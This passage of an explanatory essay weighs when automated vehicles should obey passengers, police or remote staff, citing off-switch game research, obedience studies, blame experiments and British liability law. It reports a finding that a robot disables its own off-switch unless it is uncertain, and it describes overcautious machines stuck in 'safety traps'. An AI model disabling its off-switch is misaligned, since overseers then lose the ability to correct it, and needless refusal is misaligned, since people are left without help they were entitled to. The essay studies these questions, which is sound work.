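This is true if *H* is more than about 20 times as large as *D*. Being robbed on an empty road is easily 20 times as bad as making an officer wait two minutes. The same test applies to refusing to stop, but with a much larger harm in place of *D*, because refusing a genuine stop could lead to a pursuit. Even two minutes could be too long if the officer has an urgent reason for the stop, such as smoke under the car. The car should stop immediately if its sensors or the passenger confirm the danger.

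If a car always obeys flashing lights, anyone with a cheap set can choose where it stops, including a place without witnesses. A human driver who becomes suspicious can drive off, but a passenger in a driverless taxi usually can't. Keeping the doors locked until the taxi company's staff have spoken to the police dispatcher would give the passenger some protection, though a genuine officer might need to get in quickly to help someone who is ill.

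If a car always delays, a suspect in the back seat gains two minutes to hide evidence or call friends. An impostor might learn that the car always goes to the nearest petrol station, have an accomplice wait there, and turn on his own lights when the car is a kilometre away. The company could make such an ambush harder by choosing from several busy places and giving the dispatcher the car's position. The delay should also have a fixed limit that the passenger can't extend by pressing the button again.

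While it delays, the taxi has to show that it intends to stop, or an officer may reasonably conclude that it is fleeing. Hazard lights and a low, steady speed would help, as would an announcement through an outside loudspeaker that the car is about to stop. An impostor would hear the announcement too, but he would also learn that the company had noticed him and was calling the police.

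## Who should have the last word, and who answers for the result?

Passengers should almost always be able to stop an automated vehicle but almost never be able to make it drive at someone, mainly because obeying a mistaken person does more harm in the second case. Who answers for the outcome is harder to settle. Great Britain's new law will protect a fallback user from prosecution for most of what the automated driving system (ADS) does, but in experiments, people blamed the human more than the machine when both had failed to prevent a death.

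### A rule for when to obey

Suppose a person gives the vehicle an instruction. Let *p* be the chance that she is right, *L* the harm that obeying avoids if she is right, and *C* the harm that obeying causes if she is wrong. On average, obeying avoids *p* × *L* and causes (1 − *p*) × *C*. The vehicle should obey if it avoids more harm than it causes:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Adding *p* × *C* to both sides gives *p* × (*C* + *L*) > *C*, so the vehicle should obey if:

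*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

Suppose a passenger asks the car to stop on the shoulder. If nothing is wrong, the stop wastes a few minutes and carries a small risk that another vehicle hits the car. We can count that as a harm of 1. If there is a fire in the cabin, stopping might avoid a harm of 200. The car should therefore stop if the chance of a fire is above 1 ÷ 201, or about 0.5%. That threshold is met even if 99 out of 100 such requests are mistakes.

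Suppose a passenger wants the car to drive at a man blocking it, as the people trapped in a Waymo in January 2026 might have wished. If she has misjudged him, the car may kill a harmless person, so let *C* be 500. If she is right, driving off spares her a frightening wait and perhaps an injury, so let *L* be 50 after subtracting the harm to the attacker. The threshold is 500 ÷ 550, or about 91%.

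These numbers are invented, but the contrast between the two cases doesn't depend on their exact values. Doubling *C* for the stop raises the threshold only to 1%, and halving *C* for the blocked car lowers it only to 83%. Where the car stops matters more. If there is no shoulder and the car has to stop in a fast lane, *C* might be 100 instead of 1, which raises the threshold to 33%. That is a good reason to let the car look briefly for a shoulder before it stops.

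The same rule explains why a 4.7% chance that a police stop is fake can justify a short delay but not a refusal.

### What the rule leaves out

People can learn the rule and exploit it. Suppose cars drive off whenever a passenger reports an attacker in the way, and 95 of the first 100 reports are true, which is just above the threshold. A few people then discover that a false report will make a car push through a picket line, and they make five false reports. Now only 95 of 105 reports, or 90.5%, are true, so under the rule the car would ignore every report, including the true ones.

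Under the rule, a stop button is still worth having with far more misuse, up to 199 false requests for a stop on the shoulder for every genuine emergency. But this assumes that a false request does little harm. A robber who presses the button where his accomplice is waiting does much more harm than somebody who presses it by accident.

The rule also ignores the time it takes to check a request. Suppose that remote staff can always find out whether the passenger is right, but that the delay loses 5% of the benefit of acting. For the stop on the shoulder, checking adds 10 units of harm if the request is genuine and prevents 1 if it isn't, so it is worthwhile only if fewer than one request in 11 is genuine. For driving at a person, checking adds 2.5 units and prevents 500, so staff should check unless they are more than 99.5% sure the request is genuine. A car could therefore reasonably stop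 on the shoulder before staff have checked the request, but they should check before it drives towards anyone.

Finally, the answer depends on whose harm counts. If a company counted only harm to its passengers, *C* for the blocked car might fall from 500 to 5, and the threshold would drop from 91% to 9%. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) warns more generally that an operator might override a machine to protect himself while endangering other workers. It also argues that a person should be able to overrule a machine if its only reason for refusing her order is her own safety. By that standard, an adult alone in a parked taxi may get out on a dark street against the company's advice. The standard would rarely apply on a busy road, where most decisions also affect other people.

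### When a machine should defer to a person

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a more abstract version of this problem, in which a robot is meant to serve a human but is uncertain what she wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off.

To see why waiting can be better, suppose a car estimates a 60% chance that driving on is worth 10 to the passenger and a 40% chance that it costs her 10. Driving on without asking is worth 2 on average. If the car asks and she always chooses correctly, the result is worth 6, because she lets it continue in the good cases and stops it in the bad ones. If she chooses wrongly in a share *e* of cases, asking is worth:

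6 × (1 − *e*) − 4 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

That is more than 2 as long as she is wrong less than 40% of the time. If the car were 95% sure that driving on was good, she would have to be wrong less than 5% of the time. When the stakes are equal, the car should let the passenger decide whenever she is less likely to be wrong than it is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a more general formula for a robot whose estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*²:

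benefit of waiting = *σ*² × *s* − |*μ*| × *c*

Here *s* measures how strongly the human's approval depends on the action's real value, and *c* is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot gains by waiting for her decision if it is very uncertain and her choices are informative. If she presses the switch at random, *s* is zero and the robot gains nothing by waiting.

Their example of a bad decision-maker is a toddler riding alone to preschool in an automated car. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child "a big red off switch", because the car's task is clear and a toddler is unlikely to understand what has gone wrong. They add that this reasoning would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, whose judgement is as good as anyone's.

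The model also supports warning designers that a robot overconfident in its own estimates will be hard to correct, while one that is too uncertain will be of little use. The Waymos that drove into closed motorway lanes are a real example of overconfidence, because they treated the lanes as open. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for humans who reason imperfectly, finding that the robot will disable its own off-switch unless it is uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises the original assumptions about uncertainty and human error as typically unrealistic, and extends the analysis to any pattern of either.

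In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows, but a taxi passenger doesn't know everything the car knows. She may smell smoke that the car can't detect, while the car may be tracking a motorcyclist she hasn't noticed. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of situation in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, using an example about deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and an AI assistant knows whether its code suits the old or the new one. Each combination is equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

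| Operating system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs the old code at once and asks only about the new code, the average rises to 1.75, because a mistake with the old code does little harm. So even a perfectly rational human can be better off if the machine sometimes acts without asking her.

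Garber and colleagues proved that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can decide alone. When each side knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information can mean that the machine defers to her less under the best joint strategy. A better cabin display would therefore not necessarily strengthen the case for asking the passenger. The model also ignores the delay while she answers, and a car at 100 km/h covers 83 metres in the three seconds she might need.

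### Erring on the side of obedience

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compared a robot that follows every order with one that uses past orders to work out what its owner wants. They argue that an owner should be able to take over if the car is driving too fast in snow, but that the car should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. If people sometimes give bad orders and the robot's model of them is correct, the second robot does better than the obedient one, but it has to disobey sometimes to do so.

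The result changes when the robot's model is wrong. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues removed some of the features that the human cared about from the model. The robot then disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient and did not remove its long-run advantage. A feature is also missing when a fallback user notices a broken suspension part that the ADS doesn't monitor, so the system can't take that danger into account.

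They also proposed a test for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys the first few orders, ten in their simulation, and checks whether its model can explain each one separately. If it often can't, the model is probably missing a feature and the robot should keep obeying. Overall, they advise designers to aim for robots that judge when to obey, but to "err on the side of obedience" until the models are good enough.

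This advice suits a private car whose owner gives it many instructions over the years. It suits a robotaxi less well, because a robotaxi may receive one urgent order from a stranger it never carries again. Milli and colleagues also assumed that the human and the robot share the same goal, which excludes the case of a passenger who wants to hurt someone outside the car. And in a moving car, obeying an order to stop is usually cautious, but obeying an order to accelerate usually isn't.

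A machine can also be too cautious. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a guide dog that can refuse a blind handler's command to step into the road. The dog gains a point for refusing a harmful command, loses one for refusing a harmless command, and gains nothing when the handler reaches her destination. The model includes "safety traps", where the dog can prevent harm indefinitely but the handler can never reach her destination. Hornig and Mirsky found that when both play as well as possible, they reach the destination if a safe route exists and otherwise stay in the trap.

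The passengers whose Waymo would not move while a man attacked it were in something like a safety trap. In Hornig and Mirsky's model, refusing a command changes nothing and waiting is harmless, but on a real road an attacker may break a window, or a wildfire can spread toward a stopped car. A designer who rewards a car only for avoiding collisions would overlook both dangers.

### Which passengers are qualified?

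All of these models treat the human as one person with a known tendency to make mistakes. In *I have to get out NOW from my autonomous vehicle*, Philip Koopman asks who that person should be. Requiring a qualified driver and manual controls in every vehicle that carries passengers would be the simplest answer, but it would take away much of the benefit of automation for people who can't drive or aren't fit to drive at the time.

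Any less strict rule has to set a cutoff somewhere. Koopman thinks an eight-year-old should probably not be able to leave a school vehicle in the middle of a highway to skip school. But a 14-year-old might be mature enough to demand an emergency stop when the car heads into flood water, or to get a younger sibling out when battery smoke fills the cabin. He notes that some US states license 14-year-olds to drive in special cases. Banning children from travelling alone would not solve the problem either, because some school systems rely on public transport, and automated buses would carry the same pupils.

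Drunk adults are just as difficult. The car could disable its override controls when it detects a drunk passenger, or the law could ban drunk people from cars that have such controls. The first option would leave someone who has had three glasses of wine without a stop button in a burning car. The second would keep people out of robotaxis when they most need to avoid driving. Koopman also asks whether a child should be able to change a destination that a parent entered, and whether passengers might need training or even a "rider license". He offers no solution, but points out that leaving the question open is also a policy choice.

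The decision rule answers part of this question. A stop on the shoulder needs so little evidence that almost anyone who can press a button is qualified to request one, including most eight-year-olds and most drunk adults. The doors can stay locked until the car is stationary and no traffic is approaching, so a child who wants to skip school can only delay the trip. Toddlers are an exception. If a small child presses the button 300 times for every real emergency, *p* falls below 0.5%, and someone outside the car should decide.

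Whether a passenger is qualified matters much more when she wants the car to move or wants to drive it herself. The car or the company would then need to know that she is sober and licensed, and perhaps that nobody is forcing her.

### Remote staff or a control for every passenger

Companies can make a good case for leaving these decisions to remote staff. Staff are sober and trained, they can see the road through the car's cameras, and they can apply the same policy to every passenger. A robber in the car can't reach their controls. The company is also easier to hold to account than a passenger who gets out and leaves. The result from Garber and colleagues would suggest leaving the decision to staff if they could see and hear everything the passenger can.

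Remote staff can't smell smoke, and they may not notice that one passenger is frightened of another. Koopman says people who think remote staff can solve every safety problem should spend more time waiting in customer service phone queues. Passengers or officials could not get through during the San Francisco blackout and the Wuhan breakdown, which supports his point.

Supporters of a control for every passenger point out that the passenger is the one in danger and is already in the car when the emergency begins. A stop control can also work without a phone connection, and EU rules already require a way to request a stop. Their position seems better for stopping, because the threshold for a stop is so low that requiring staff approval would add little but delay.

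The case is much weaker for a control that makes the car go. A passenger knows about the attacker at her window but may not see the cyclist behind him. Remote staff can check her account against the camera footage. A company could let the passenger stop the car without permission but require both her request and a staff member's approval to move it past a person. This would sometimes leave her stuck, as happened in January 2026, and the company would have to accept responsibility for that and for any collision.

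### Control without a button

A person can influence a car without having the last word. In *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis written at Delft, Suryana (2026) applies an idea from the debate over automated weapons, that people have meaningful control of a system if it meets two conditions. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, such as a passenger's wish to arrive on time or a cyclist's need for space. The "tracing" condition requires that people can trace responsibility for what happens back to particular humans.

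An override button does not guarantee either. If a car slows near a cyclist because its designers took her safety into account, it satisfies tracking in that situation without anyone pressing a button. A passenger who has two seconds to press the button and doesn't know what the car has detected would be a poor person to hold responsible.

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked 18 experts what reasons a car should consider. In one question, a car is taking a passenger to an important meeting when it comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. Double yellow lines forbid overtaking, but the opposite lane is empty. The experts' answers fell into 13 categories of reasons. They consistently put safety first, but accepted that a car might sometimes depart from the traffic rules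 for a good reason.

In that case, a passenger who orders the car to overtake adds one reason to the list, and the cyclist has reasons of her own. The main advantage of this approach over asking who has the last word is that it gives weight to people who can't override the car. Its weakness is that somebody still has to decide how much each reason counts. Suryana and colleagues found their experts mainly through professional networks, and 12 of the 18 worked in universities. Ordinary passengers and cyclists might weigh the same reasons differently.

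In one of the propositions his thesis offers for debate, Suryana says the only way to keep human operators feeling responsible during automated driving is to make sure they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If he is right, we can't expect a fallback user to feel responsible for the road while the system lets her relax with a film.

### Whom people blame after a crash

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) reports three online experiments in which US residents read short descriptions of fatal crashes. In the first, 786 people read about cars with a main driver and a second driver who could intervene. Each driver could be a human or a machine. In one story, the main driver was correctly staying in lane when the second driver swerved and killed a pedestrian. In the other, the main driver was heading for a pedestrian,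 and the second driver did not intervene.

Participants rated, on scales up to 100, how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it. The table gives the combined averages for cars with both a human and a machine driver.

| Main driver | Second driver | What went wrong | Human's rating | Machine's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Human | Human intervened wrongly | 87 | 16 |
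| Human | Machine | Machine intervened wrongly | 19 | 84 |
| Machine | Human | Human failed to intervene | 73 | 57 |
| Human | Machine | Machine failed to intervene | 78 | 53 |

When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, with no significant difference between humans and machines. When both made a mistake, participants blamed the machine less than the human. They rated humans and machines as equally competent, so lower expectations of the machine don't explain the difference. The machine's blame rating was about 68 when it shared the driving with a second machine, so sharing with a human seems to have reduced the blame it received.

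The second experiment, with 779 people, added cars with only one driver. A machine that failed to avoid a pedestrian was rated 76 when it drove alone, but 60 when a human was supposed to supervise it. People inside the fully automated car were still rated 33, although they had no part in the driving. In the third experiment, with 973 people, the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, and Awad and colleagues found no significant difference between humans and machines.

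They worry that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers when a human has also made a mistake, which would weaken the pressure to build safer cars. They suggest that national regulation may have to supply that pressure instead. The finding also suggests that if a company installs a stop button, people might blame the passenger for not pressing it, even if she had no realistic chance to do so in time.

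That is an extrapolation, because none of the participants in these experiments read about a passenger with a stop button. They were paid online workers who judged simple stories in which it was clear who had made the mistake. A jury would hear days of evidence, much of it about what the human could have known. Attitudes may also have changed since 2017, when robotaxis were a novelty.

### Liability around a takeover request in Great Britain

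Great Britain's law divides responsibility much more precisely, although the full scheme is not yet running. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a person is a vehicle's user-in-charge only while she is in a position to control it, an automated feature is on, and she is not controlling the vehicle herself. Every authorised vehicle must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is responsible for how the vehicle drives, according to the law firm SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*.

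*Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), Part 2 of the Act, gives the user-in-charge immunity from prosecution for the vehicle's use of lights and signals, but not for her own condition or qualifications. If the law requires her to be sober or to hold a licence, she can't use the fact that the ADS was driving as an excuse.

The Act calls a takeover request a "transition demand", and the time allowed for responding is the transition period. Suppose a car on a motorway issues a demand with a ten-second transition period. The table applies the criminal rules to four possible outcomes.

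| Time after the demand | What happens | The user's position |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | The ADS drives into the car ahead | Protected, because she was still the user-in-charge |
| 8 s | She takes over and drives carefully, but can't avoid a lorry that the ADS had steered towards | Protected, because the vehicle created the danger |
| 8 s | She takes over and swerves into a motorcyclist without looking | Answers for her own driving |
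| 14 s | She has not responded, and the car commits a driving offence | Normally no longer protected |

The second outcome is a sensible addition because without it, a user would have a reason not to touch the wheel in an emergency. Touching it could make her responsible for a crash that the ADS had made unavoidable. She loses the protection only if her own driving then falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver and contributes to the offence. The law does not specify how much to expect of a careful driver who was watching a film two seconds earlier, so the courts will probably have to decide.

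The fourth outcome is less harsh than it looks, because the vehicle has duties too. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, it must alert the user again when the transition period ends, and must "deal safely" with a user who fails to take over. Under the Act, she keeps her protection if the vehicle breaches that duty. So a user who ignores the demand doesn't automatically answer for everything the car does afterwards.

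These rules cover criminal liability. Compensation works differently, as the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Green light for self driving cars* (2024) explains. Under a 2018 act, insurers first pay the injured person and then recover the money. An injured cyclist therefore doesn't have to wait while a manufacturer and a driver argue about who was in control.

A passenger in a taxi without driving controls is not a user-in-charge. She isn't driving, so she would rarely need protection from driving offences. It would be reasonable to hold her responsible for a request she knew was false, but not for an honest mistake. If passengers feared prosecution for pressing a stop button over a burning smell that turned out to come from a lorry ahead, some would hesitate during a real fire.

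### What recorded data can prove

In the British example, crashes at 9.8 and 10.2 seconds could have different legal consequences for the user. At 100 km/h, the car travels 11 metres in the 0.4 seconds between them. Investigators therefore need accurate times for the demand, the user's first input, the end of ADS control, and the collision. UN Regulation 157 already requires cars with automated lane keeping to record when the system switches on or off, issues a takeover request, or reduces or suppresses the driver's input.

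Such a record can show that the car sounded a warning and that the user turned the wheel 3.1 seconds later, but not whether she understood the warning, or whether she reacted to a hazard she saw or was just startled by the noise. Suryana found the same limit in simulator experiments for the Delft thesis. Data on driving behaviour could capture part of how well the car responded to human reasons, but could not alone show whether people could trace responsibility to someone.

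The data also can't prove what would have happened if the person had done nothing. Working that out requires a simulation, which can be as hard for outsiders to check as Waymo's simulation of the 2018 motorcycle crash.

A taxi's log might record when someone requested a stop but not who pressed the button. If two passengers later blame each other, only a cabin camera could settle the dispute, and many people would rather not be filmed on every journey. A company could limit the intrusion by keeping only the footage from the minute before and after an emergency request.

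Companies should record every stop request, including those that the car or its staff refused, even though EU rules don't require it. Otherwise nobody can estimate *p*. If 30 of 1,000 passengers who pressed a stop button had faced a real emergency, *p* would be about 3%, well above the 0.5% needed for a stop on the shoulder.

Driving at a person who blocks the car would require far better records. A company would need 32 true reports in a row before it could be 95% confident that more than 91% of such reports are true. Attacks of this kind are rare, and one false report among the 32 would mean collecting many more.
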